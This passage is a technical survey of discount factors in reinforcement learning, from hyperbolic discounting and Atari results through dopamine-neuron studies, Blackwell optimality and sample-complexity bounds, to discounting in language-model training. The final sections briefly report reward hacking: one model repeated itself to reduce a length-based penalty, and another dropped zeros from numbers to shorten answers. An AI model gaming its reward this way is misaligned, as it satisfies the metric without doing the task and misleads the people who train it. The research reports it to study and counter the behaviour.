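Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent makes a single choice among several paths. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. In each test episode, the environment draws a hidden hazard rate from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, and the agent gets nothing if it dies on the way. The agent trains without any hazard, so hyperbolic discounting is its only preparation for these risks.

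The expected reward from path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). Paths 4 and 5 are tied for best, at 2.22. An agent with γ = 0.99 values path 7 at about 4.3, although the path's true expected reward is 2.0. The table shows the mean squared error of the agents' estimates over all paths.

| True hazard distribution | Discounting | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
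| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 |
| | Exponential, various γ | 0.566 to 2.809 |
| Uniform, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.235 |
| | Exponential, γ = 0.975 | 0.266 |
| | Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 0.470 |
| | Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 4.029 |

The very small error in the first row confirms that the approximation works when the agent's beliefs match the environment. When they don't, the advantage of hyperbolic discounting is less reliable. The best exponential agent had a lower error than the hyperbolic agent whose k was half the correct value, and the gap between hyperbolic discounting and γ = 0.975 was small under the uniform distribution.

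A designer might also care more about the agent's choice than about its estimates. Fedus and colleagues report that an agent with γ = 0.975 chose the right path even though its value estimates were wrong. Those errors would matter if that path were unavailable and the agent had to compare the others. The researchers expect hyperbolic discounting to help only if the hazard rate is uncertain and the agent has to choose between smaller, nearer rewards and larger, more distant ones. If the hazard rate is known, a single value of γ is correct.

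### The source of the gain in Atari games

Fedus and colleagues then added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and tested it on 19 randomly chosen Atari games with three runs per game. The hyperbolic agent scored higher than Rainbow on 14 of the games, sometimes by a large margin.

The hyperbolic agent differed from Rainbow in two ways. It learned values for many discount factors, and it chose actions by their hyperbolic average. Another agent, trained to separate these effects, learned the same set of values but acted on those for a single γ. It did about as well as the hyperbolic agent, with no significant difference. The improvement over Rainbow therefore came mainly from learning several horizons at once, rather than from hyperbolic preferences. Those preferences were of little use in Atari games, because the games contain no hidden hazard rate that changes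 from episode to episode.

Learning several horizons can help because all the outputs share the network's earlier layers. Predicting rewards at both short and long range gives those layers more to learn from, even if the agent uses only one of the predictions. Researchers call such an extra prediction an auxiliary task. The result is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that training a critic on every horizon removed the advantage of acting on a short one.

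The benefit of the extra horizons depended on the rest of the algorithm. When Fedus and colleagues added them to C51, a simpler relative of Rainbow, scores rose in 9 of 10 games. They then added prioritised replay, which makes the agent train more often on experiences it predicted badly, and this lowered scores in 4 of the 10. They set the priorities by averaging the prediction errors over all the discount factors. In preliminary runs, using only the error for the largest γ looked better.

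This evidence favours the view that discount factors are aids to learning. The extra discount factors improved performance without describing anything about the task, and the agent could act using only one of them.

### Counting delay from the start of the episode

The hyperbolic Atari agent restarts its hyperbolic discounting at every step, so it is time-inconsistent. Pathworld could not reveal this problem because it involves only a single decision. Following earlier work by Schultheis and colleagues, *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) argues that the agent's policy need not be optimal for any fixed objective.

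Their alternative measures every delay from the start of the episode. If d(t) is the weight of a reward at step t, the Bellman equation becomes

q(t, s, a) = expected value of [R + (d(t + 1)/d(t)) · max q(t + 1, s′, a′)]

The ratio d(t + 1)/d(t) replaces γ. For exponential discounting, it equals γ at every step. For a hyperbola with k = 1, it rises from 1/2 at the start to 10/11 nine steps later, so values and policies depend on the time as well as the state. In a task of known length, a program can compute them exactly by working backwards from the last step.

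Moghimi and colleagues also adapt the method that combines many discount factors. If wᵢ is the initial weight of discount factor γᵢ, its weight at step t is

wᵢγᵢᵗ / Σ wⱼγⱼᵗ

where the sum runs over all the discount factors. Take two of them, 0.9 and 0.99, with equal initial weights. After 20 steps the weights are 13 and 87 per cent, and after 50 steps they are 1 and 99 per cent. These are also the probabilities that an agent would assign to the two survival rates after living that long, if it had considered them equally likely at first. The formula therefore does what Sozou's model requires and counts survival as evidence that the environment is safe.

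Such an agent still chooses $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but chooses the larger sum when both are delayed by a year. Unlike an agent that restarts its hyperbolic discounting from the present at each step, it keeps to that second choice when the year is over. Moghimi and colleagues describe it as capturing human preference reversals, but it captures only those between separate problems. It does not reproduce reversals that happen as time passes within one problem, such as planning to do a tax return and then putting it off at the last minute.

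They compared the two hyperbolic methods on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game and a fifth of the usual amount of training. They added three further baselines:

| Compared with the time-consistent agent | Games in which the time-consistent agent did better | Its median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola restarted at each step | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| The same, with the time as an extra input | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
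| Many discount factors, acting on the largest | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Single γ of 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

Giving the restarted agent a clock removed more than half of its median disadvantage, so much of the original gap came from knowing the time rather than from consistent discounting. The two exponential agents also had no clock, which may explain part of their deficit. Moghimi and colleagues measured performance with clipped rewards, which are limited in size for training, so the gains may not carry over to the games' own scores.

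Comparing the baselines supports the earlier finding about auxiliary tasks. An agent that learned values for many discount factors and acted on those for the largest beat an agent with a single γ of 0.99 in 30 of the 50 games, though the median improvement was only 9.6 per cent. Acting on the largest γ also lengthens the horizon, so the extra predictions may not account for all of the improvement.

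Hyperbolic discounting is a problem in tasks that never end because the ratio between successive weights approaches one, so the Bellman update is no longer a contraction with a fixed margin. Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping the ratio at some value below one, so that the agent discounts hyperbolically at first and exponentially afterwards. A sum over a finite set of discount factors has a similar effect, because the largest factor eventually dominates the sum. In both cases, the designer still has to choose the single γ that sets the long-run discount rate.

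### Other uses of several discount factors

Agent57, described earlier, chose among policies with different discount factors. Other methods use several discount factors to estimate one value, or to make predictions over many horizons.

Romoff and colleagues (2019) split a long-horizon value function into parts. Let V₁ be the value at γ₁ = 0.9 and V₂ the value at γ₂ = 0.99, and let W be the difference V₂ − V₁. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

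W(s) = expected value of [(γ₂ − γ₁)V₁(s′) + γ₂W(s′)]

With a reward of 1 per step, V₁ is 10 and W is 90, which add up to the correct value of 100. The agent can learn V₁ faster because it depends mostly on about the next ten steps, while W accounts for longer-term effects. The sum still has the horizon of the larger γ, so the method changes how the agent learns but not the objective.

Sherstan and colleagues (2018) proposed γ-nets, which take the discount factor as an input. Such a network can estimate a state's value at any γ the designer chooses, including those between the ones used in training. The networks Xu and colleagues trained, described earlier, also took γ as an input.

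Reinke and colleagues (2017) used an ensemble of discounting learners to imitate average-reward learning. In the task with two loops, learners with γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9 find different loops. An agent that compares the reward per step from their two policies picks the better one, even though neither learner maximises average reward. An ensemble can choose only from the policies its members have found, so at least one member needs a γ high enough to find the best policy.

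A designer can also give different rewards different discount factors. Fedus and colleagues mention work on hard exploration games in which the agent used one γ for the game's rewards and another for an exploration bonus. Here the discount factors do describe separate objectives, because each applies to a different kind of reward.

### Discount rates in dopamine neurons

Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal something like the temporal-difference error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it now has reason to expect. Two papers in *Nature* in June 2025 reported that these neurons differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards.

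In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained eight mice to associate four smells with a drop of water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They identified 78 dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that met their criteria, which included a clear response to the smells. The average response was weaker for longer delays, but some neurons responded strongly only to the smell for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay increased.

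The fitted discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward 3.75 seconds away has 11 per cent of its full weight at the average discount factor, 2 per cent at one standard deviation below it and 38 per cent at one standard deviation above. An exponential curve fitted individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one. An earlier study had found hyperbolic discounting in single neurons, but Masset and colleagues suspect that its use of unexpected rewards for the zero-delay condition distorted the curve.

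A mixture of neurons that each discount exponentially could still produce roughly hyperbolic discounting in the whole animal, for the same reason that the integral works in Fedus's algorithm. If three neurons have discount factors of 0.35, 0.56 and 0.77, their average weight falls by 44 per cent in the first second, but by only about 25 per cent per second between the fifth second and the tenth, when the neuron with the highest discount factor contributes nearly all of the remaining weight.

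Using several discount factors also makes it possible to distinguish the size of a reward from its delay. At γ = 0.9, a value of 5.9 could mean a reward of 5.9 now or a reward of 10 in five steps. At γ = 0.8, the immediate reward is still worth 5.9 but the delayed one is worth 3.3, so comparing the two values distinguishes the cases. Masset and colleagues applied this idea to the recordings and estimated from the neurons' combined response how long the mouse would have to wait. Their estimates were generally better than those from a model with one discount factor, except at the shortest delay.

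They also recorded 90 neurons in 13 mice as a virtual corridor moved past and a reward arrived after about seven seconds. Some neurons became more active as the reward approached and others became less active. A model in which all the neurons share one value function but each has its own discount factor could explain both patterns. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that a neuron's discount factor, or at least its rank among those of other neurons, is partly a stable property of the cell.

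Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, developed a model in which neurons differ in their sensitivity to both the timing and the size of rewards. Sousa (2024) describes the model as learning the joint distribution of future rewards over time and magnitude. The data came from 43 identified neurons in six animals, with 17 of the neurons from a single animal.

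Sousa and colleagues' results suggest that neurons' discount factors are not entirely fixed. When they removed the longest delay from the experiment, the discount factors tended to fall, although the evidence was modest (p = 0.04). Removing the shortest delay had no clear effect. Five neurons had estimated discount factors above one, which would give later rewards more weight than earlier ones. Three of these had no recordings at zero delay, and the excess above one was no longer significant after an adjustment for the missing data. A neuron's discount factor could shift without changing its rank among the neurons, so these findings needn't conflict with those of Masset and colleagues.

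Results from other species also point to a range of horizons. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats reflect different horizons in different parts of the striatum, which receives input from dopamine neurons. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes two example neurons in monkeys, one best fitted by γ = 0.66 and the other by γ = 0, meaning it responded only to the immediate reward.

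Masset's experiments did not measure how patient the mice were, because the mice did not choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The closest behavioural measure was how much they licked before the water arrived, which did not correlate with the discount factors of their neurons in either task. The recordings support the idea that brains learn over several horizons in parallel, but they don't show how an animal combines these signals when it makes a decision. The same set of neurons could support patient or impatient behaviour, depending on the weight each one gets. To connect the neurons to time preference, researchers would have to record them while animals choose between rewards at different delays, and preferably alter their activity to see whether the choices change.

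## Whether a discount factor close to one settles the dispute

In the task with two loops, an agent with any γ above about 0.84 chooses the loop with the higher average reward. In any task with finitely many states and actions, a large enough γ leads to the same behaviour as maximising average reward. This could make the choice between discounting and average reward seem unimportant, but the required γ can be extremely close to one, and average reward is itself an incomplete guide to behaviour.

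### Blackwell-optimal policies

In a 1962 paper, David Blackwell split discounted values into an average and a differential part. He also proved there that every finite task has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to one. Such a policy, now called Blackwell-optimal, also earns the highest possible average reward.

The proof uses the fact that a state's value under a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many states and deterministic policies, there is some γ below one beyond which no two policies change order at any state. The policy that is best just above that γ therefore remains best as γ approaches one.

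Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. A designer who knew it could choose a higher γ and use any ordinary discounted algorithm. Their example has one decision with three options:

| Option | Rewards | Discounted return | Undiscounted total |
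|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, then nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 6, −8, then nothing | 6γ − 8γ² | −2 |
| 3 | 0, 8/3, −16/9, then nothing | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² | 8/9 |

Option 2 is best for γ between 0.25 and 0.5, and option 1 is best everywhere else. But option 3 ties with option 1 at exactly 0.75, so an algorithm run there could return option 3. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75, although option 1 is optimal from 0.5 upwards.

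Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times, at any chosen values of γ, if the task has enough states. A designer who raises γ until the policy stops changing therefore can't be sure that it won't change again at a higher γ.

### How close to one is close enough

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the Blackwell discount factor is below

1 − 1/[2N^(N/2 + 2) · (L + 1)^N], with N = 2|S| − 1 and L = 2|S| · R · m^(2|S|) · 4^|S|

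Here |S| is the number of states, m is a common denominator of all the rewards and transition probabilities, and R is the largest reward in units of 1/m. The bound comes from a result in number theory that two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients cannot be arbitrarily close together. For any two policies, there is such a polynomial with roots at 1 and at any discount factor where their ranking changes.

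The task with two loops has nine states, and for it the bound is about 1 − 10⁻¹³². The true threshold is 0.84. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, obtain a much better bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. In terms of the effective horizon, it is

1/(1 − γ) ≤ 1 + 4W · M^(n − 1) · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋)

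where n is the number of states, W the largest reward (rewards are whole numbers), M the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and C a binomial coefficient. For the two loops this gives a horizon of 2,017 steps, or a γ of about 0.9995, which a program could actually use.

The two loops involve no chance, so M is 1. With random transitions, the factor M^(n − 1) grows exponentially with the number of states, and Allamigeon and colleagues give a task in which this growth actually occurs. In one version, an agent can wait for a step, with a reward of 0, or toss a coin, with a reward of −1. Heads leads to another toss, with no further penalty, and tails sends the agent back to the start. After ten heads in a row, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

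An agent that maximises average reward keeps paying to try until it succeeds. If success takes ten heads in a row, each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning a prize worth roughly the effective horizon, so a discounting agent pays to try only if its horizon is longer than about 1,030 steps. The required horizon rises to about a million steps if success takes twenty heads, and to about 9,500 if it takes ten but the coin lands heads only 40 per cent of the time.

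So a designer who doesn't know the coin's odds can't work out the threshold, and an agent that has never tossed ten heads in a row has no data on the reward that follows. Naik and colleagues object more generally that the critical γ depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which is part of what the agent is supposed to learn, and that most algorithms become less stable as γ rises.

The bounds don't remove this difficulty, because computing them requires knowing the denominators of the transition probabilities. They are more useful when somebody has written down the whole model. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that linear programming can then find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. For two-player games, *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) reports that its bounds are still too close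 to one to yield a fast algorithm.

### What average reward leaves out

Suppose two policies both earn 1 per step forever, but one first collects an extra 100. Over T steps their averages are 1 + 100/T and 1, and the difference vanishes as T grows. Average reward therefore ranks them equally, as it did the company's two controllers earlier, and would do so however large the extra reward was. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call the criterion "often too asymptotic". The three options in the table above all have an average reward of zero, so even option 2, which loses 2 overall, counts as optimal.

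Bias optimality breaks such ties. "Bias" here means the differential value, not statistical bias. A bias-optimal policy has the highest average reward and, among policies with that average reward, the highest differential value in every state. It takes the extra 100, and it picks option 1.

Discounting leads to the same rule as γ approaches one. The average reward times the effective horizon then outweighs the rest of a policy's discounted value, and if two policies tie on that term, their differential values decide. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes how Arthur Veinott extended this sequence of comparisons in 1969. The rest of the discounted value is a series in rising powers of (1 − γ)/γ, and each term can break a tie left by the earlier ones. A Blackwell-optimal policy does at least as well as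 every other policy when all the terms are compared in order.

For example, a single reward of 1 now and a single reward of 1 on the next step have the same average (zero) and the same differential value (1). Blackwell optimality favours the earlier one, because 1 is greater than γ for every γ below one. (*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper discussed in the next section, uses this property to favour short answers among equally accurate ones.)

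Blackwell optimality still gives the long-run reward rate absolute priority. If the policy without the extra 100 earned 1.000001 per step instead of 1, it would be the only one of the two that is Blackwell optimal, even though it would need 100 million steps to catch up, or more than three years at one decision a second. A designer who minds the wait has a time preference and must express it through γ or a deadline.

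Average-reward algorithms break some ties without being designed to. If two actions lead to the same state and one earns 100 more, the average-reward Bellman equation gives that action a value 100 higher, so the agent takes it. But the equation can have several solutions, as in the earlier example of two rooms where staying earns 1 per step and moving between them gives −5. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 3 if it enters the first room and nothing if it enters the second. One solution puts the second room's value 5 above the first's, and an agent using it enters the second room and misses the bonus.

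Finding a bias-optimal policy therefore takes more work. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) outlines a method that first estimates the highest average reward and narrows the choice to actions consistent with it, then looks for the best differential values among those actions. Boone and Tuynman constructed learning algorithms for bias optimality and for every stricter criterion up to Blackwell's, all with a probability of error that shrinks to zero. They also proved that a learner can stop after a finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman optimality conditions. If two endless loops give noisy rewards with exactly the same average, no finite sample can rule out a tiny difference that would reverse the choice between them.

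### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A permanent loss counts in full in the average reward, unlike a temporary one. For example, a machine might earn 1 per step at normal speed and 2 at high speed, but at high speed it has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of breaking down for good, after which it earns nothing. Always running at high speed gives an average reward of zero, because the machine is certain to break eventually, while always running at normal speed gives an average of 1.

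The discounted value of the working machine is 1/(1 − γ) at normal speed and 2/(1 − 0.999γ) at high speed.

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| High speed | 182 | 1,001 | 1,818 |

The ranking changes at γ = 1/1.001, or about 0.999. If the chance of a breakdown were one in a million, γ would have to exceed 0.999999 for the agent to protect the machine. An agent with γ = 0.99 is correctly maximizing its return when it runs the machine at high speed, since a breakdown that is probably hundreds of steps away hardly affects that return. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether anyone needs the machine after the breakdown.

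Even with the right criterion, the agent still has to learn how dangerous high speed is. If it learns by trial and error on one real machine, it may discover the risk only by breaking the machine, and then no policy can raise its average reward above zero. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, note that no learner can guarantee low losses in such environments, because it may get trapped among low-reward states before it has learned to avoid them. The convergence proof for differential Q-learning excludes the problem by assuming that every state can be reached from every other.

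### Learning when γ is near one

Even if the two criteria agree as γ approaches one, the algorithms might still differ in how well they learn. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002), in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, compared them for a fixed policy whose values are estimated as weighted sums of features. As γ approaches one, the values discounted learning finds approach the differential values average-reward learning finds, apart from a constant offset.

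Discounted learning usually has one feature that is the same in every state, and its weight has to account for the offset common to all state values. If the feature equals 1, γ is 0.99 and the step size is 0.1, each update closes on average only 0.1 per cent of the remaining gap between the estimated and true offsets. If the feature equals 10, each update closes 10 per cent, because the feature's size affects both how much the weight changes and how much that change alters the value.

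Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that, with suitable scaling, the two methods also behave similarly during learning. They suggest that some earlier experiments may have found faster learning with average reward because a constant feature was badly scaled. Reward centering addresses the same offset. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analyze only the evaluation of a given policy, so their results don't show that the two criteria choose the same policy at a γ of 0.99.

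Value iteration repeats the Bellman update for every state. The contraction argument guarantees a tenfold cut in error after 230 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and after 2,302 at γ = 0.999, but it gives no guarantee at γ = 1. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) prove in *Revisiting Value Iteration* that the error shrinks by a constant factor even at γ = 1, if the optimal policy is unique and always ends up in the same set of recurring states. They measure error by its span, the largest error minus the smallest, which leaves out any offset common to all states.

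Their bound on the number of sweeps for a tenfold cut is roughly

ln 10/[ln(1/γ) + ln(1/ι)/n²]

where n is the number of states and ι is a number below one that depends on the environment. The second term in the brackets doesn't shrink as γ rises. If it were 0.01, a tenfold cut would take about 115 sweeps at γ = 0.99, 209 at 0.999 and 230 at γ = 1. Because of the n², however, the guarantee is weak for large environments, even though Mustafin and colleagues found fast convergence in the small examples they ran.

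### How much data each criterion needs

Theorists usually compare data requirements by giving the learner a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, finding a policy whose discounted return is within ε of the best takes, in the worst case, about

SA/[(1 − γ)³ε²]

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For average reward, Zurek and Chen proved that about SAH/ε² samples are enough, and that no method can do better in general. H is the span of the optimal policy's differential values, which is how much more total reward the best starting state yields than the worst. This result covers tasks in which the agent can recover from any mistake.

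ε has a different meaning in each formula, so the cube exaggerates how many more samples discounting requires. An error of ε per step adds up to ε/(1 − γ) in the discounted return. Replacing ε with ε/(1 − γ) in the discounted formula gives SA/[(1 − γ)ε²], which has the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where the average-reward formula has H.

Zurek and Chen also proved a sharper discounted bound, SAH/[(1 − γ)²ε²], for environments with a given H. The same conversion turns this into SAH/ε², which doesn't contain γ. A learner with a simulator and a table therefore doesn't necessarily need more data to reach the same accuracy per step over a longer horizon.

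They obtain the average-reward result the same way. The learner solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − ε/H, which is 0.999 if H is 10 and the permitted error is 0.01 per step. That γ may be well below the Blackwell discount factor, because finding a nearly optimal policy doesn't require distinguishing between policies whose average rewards differ only slightly.

The designer would have to know H to choose this γ, and estimating H reliably can take an impractical amount of data. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, avoid this problem by choosing γ from the data. With n samples of every state-action pair, their algorithm tries each power of two between √n and n as the effective horizon. If n is 10,000, for example, it tries seven horizons, from 128 to 8,192 steps. For each horizon it computes a policy and a cautious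 lower estimate of that policy's average reward, and it keeps the policy with the highest estimate. The algorithm needs about as much data as it would if H were known.

Q-learning, which doesn't build a model, has weaker guarantees. In *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a version that changes γ and the step size on a schedule. The table compares the bounds, again without constants and logarithms, for H = 10 and an error of 0.01 per step.

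| Method | Samples per state-action pair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, γ chosen from H or from the data | H/ε² | 100,000 |
| Model-free method with extra noise reduction (Lee and colleagues, 2025) | H²/ε² | 1 million |
| Scheduled Q-learning, to estimate the best average reward | H³/ε³ | 1 billion |
| Scheduled Q-learning, to find a good policy | H⁵/ε⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

These are upper bounds, so Q-learning may need much less data than the amounts in the last two rows. Jiao and colleagues improved on the exponents of 5 and 8 from an earlier analysis of a similar algorithm.

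When choices can be irreversible, the bound also depends on B, the longest time, on average, that any policy can spend in states it will eventually leave for good. The bound becomes SA(B + H)/ε², and Zurek and Chen prove that the dependence on B is unavoidable. In the machine example, the differential values under normal running are zero whether the machine is working or broken, so H is zero. But B is 1,000, and the learner has to sample high speed about 1,000 times before it can expect to see a breakdown. If the chance of a breakdown were one in a million, B would be a million. The method that chooses γ from the data doesn't cover tasks with irreversible choices.

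### Where the choice still matters

The dispute over continuing tasks is mostly settled if values fit in a table, the agent can recover from its mistakes, and the designer knows how long an action's effects last. A γ matched to that horizon then yields nearly the highest average reward with about the same amount of data. The designer only has to decide whether one-off gains and losses matter.

Blackwell's proof does not cover a limited model, because it assumes a finite set of policies that includes one that takes the best action in every state. The robot from the section on never-ending tasks must behave the same way in both rooms, but can mix its two actions in any proportion. The table shows how often it should choose action x for each starting room.

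| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting in room A | 55.9% | 43.6% | 42.5% | 42.4% |
| Starting in room B | 37.4% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The two rows never match exactly for any γ below one, so no Blackwell-optimal policy exists among those the robot can follow. But at γ = 0.99 the difference lowers reward by less than 0.001 per step, out of about 3.1. Naik and colleagues' objection that there is no best policy is therefore correct here but has almost no practical effect. Their objection about learning matters more, since several of the deep algorithms tested without resets did much worse at γ = 0.999 than at 0.99, even with centered rewards.

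Average reward can also fail when the model is limited. A neural network that outputs action probabilities usually gives every action some chance. If such a network controls the machine, it will sometimes choose high speed and eventually break it, so every policy it can represent has an average reward of zero. A network that chooses high speed once in a million steps earns about a billion before the breakdown, and one that always chooses it earns 2,000, but their average rewards are the same. The underlying problem, which Grand-Clément and Petrik point out, is that a tiny change in a policy can make its average reward jump. Discounted values change smoothly, and at γ = 0.9999 they are just under 10,000 for the first network and 1,818 for the second.

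## Discounting in the training of language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and reinforcement learning can treat each token as an action. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual set-up in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so the transitions involve no chance, and all the randomness comes from the policy, which is the model itself. An episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, and the reward usually arrives only then. For a maths problem, the reward might be 1 if a checking program accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't.

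### Why γ is usually 1

Nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, according to Yang and colleagues. Every answer has a finite length, so the return is finite without discounting. With a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, the undiscounted expected return is the probability of a correct answer, which the designer usually wants to raise.

Two technical reasons for a lower γ in games and robotics are weaker for language models. Noise accumulates when a return adds up many noisy rewards, but a single reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, however long the answer is. Errors in value estimates also accumulate at high γ when each estimate relies on the next, but most current methods have no critic and learn directly from the rewards of complete answers.

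A γ that works well in Atari games would also discount the final reward for a long answer to almost nothing at the first token. The table shows how much remains.

| Length of answer | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

At γ = 0.99, a model that needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem would get a higher expected return from guessing immediately, with a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, than from solving it.

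### Discounting to shorten answers

Long answers take computing time and keep users waiting, so a designer may want a reward that falls with length. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, proposed multiplying the reward for a correct answer by γ to the power of the number of reasoning tokens. They were concerned about models that reason at length even about questions as simple as 2 + 3. They also suggested training one model with several discount factors, each paired with an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible" or "Take as much time as needed". The user could then choose the trade-off between speed and thoroughness through the prompt.

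Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a discount does when γ is just below one. A correct answer of τ tokens earns γ to the power τ − 1, which is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)(τ − 1). If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct ones, the expected return is therefore about

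p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

As γ approaches one, the term containing L shrinks towards zero, so the policy with the highest p is best. If two policies have the same p, the one with the shorter correct answers is better. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy, one that stays optimal as γ approaches one, follows this order of priorities.

Suppose a model can answer in three ways. The first is right 90 per cent of the time and takes 201 tokens, the second is equally accurate and takes 151, and the third is right 85 per cent of the time and takes 51. For any γ between 0 and 1, the second has a higher return than the first. But the third has the highest return if γ is below about 0.9994. At γ = 0.99, its return is 0.51, compared with 0.20 for the second.

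The approximation is accurate only when γ is very close to one, and longer texts require γ to be even closer. The error is at most (1 − γ)²(H − 1)(H − 2)/2, where H is the length limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, this bound is 0.02 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999 the bound is 2.1, which is too large to be useful because returns lie between 0 and 1.

A Blackwell-optimal policy also has to exist. The robot in the previous section had none because it could mix its actions in any proportion, and a language model in training can do the same. Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by considering the model in use, when it always picks its most probable token, because the number of such policies is finite. However, their bound on how close γ must be to one depends on the number of possible token sequences, so it is far too strict to help a designer choose a value.

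In their experiments, they gave each answer the score

γ^K · (reward for correctness) + (reward for format)

where K counts only the reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed, or shortened the answer itself by dropping zeros from long numbers. They also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can forget how to reason.

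The table gives results for two open-weight models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

| Test and model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

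Answers became 13 to 22 per cent shorter with almost no change in accuracy, partly because Ayoub and colleagues chose the γ that gave the shortest answers among the values that kept training accuracy at least as high as without discounting. For a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ kept shortening the answers but could also make them less accurate.

They point out that a small fixed penalty per token produces the same order of priorities as discounting. But a wrong answer gets zero reward under discounting whatever its length, while a fixed penalty encourages the model to give up quickly on questions it is likely to get wrong.

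### Which tokens get the credit

In Ayoub's method, every token in an answer shares the same discounted score. A more common use of γ discounts the reward separately for each token, according to how far that token is from the end. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, did this with PPO and gave each type of reward its own discount factor:

advantage = Σ [γ₁ˡ · (correctness reward) + γ₂ˡ · (repetition penalty)] − V(s)

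Here l is the delay in tokens, the sum runs over all delays, and V is the critic's estimate. The model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to reason at length from another model's answers, and it could write about 14,000 tokens per problem. Its reward for correctness penalised short wrong answers more than long ones, to encourage longer reasoning on difficult problems. With enough training, the model learned to reduce the penalty by repeating itself. Yeo and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.05 from the reward at each token of a repeated passage.

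The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests for some of the combinations they tried.

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
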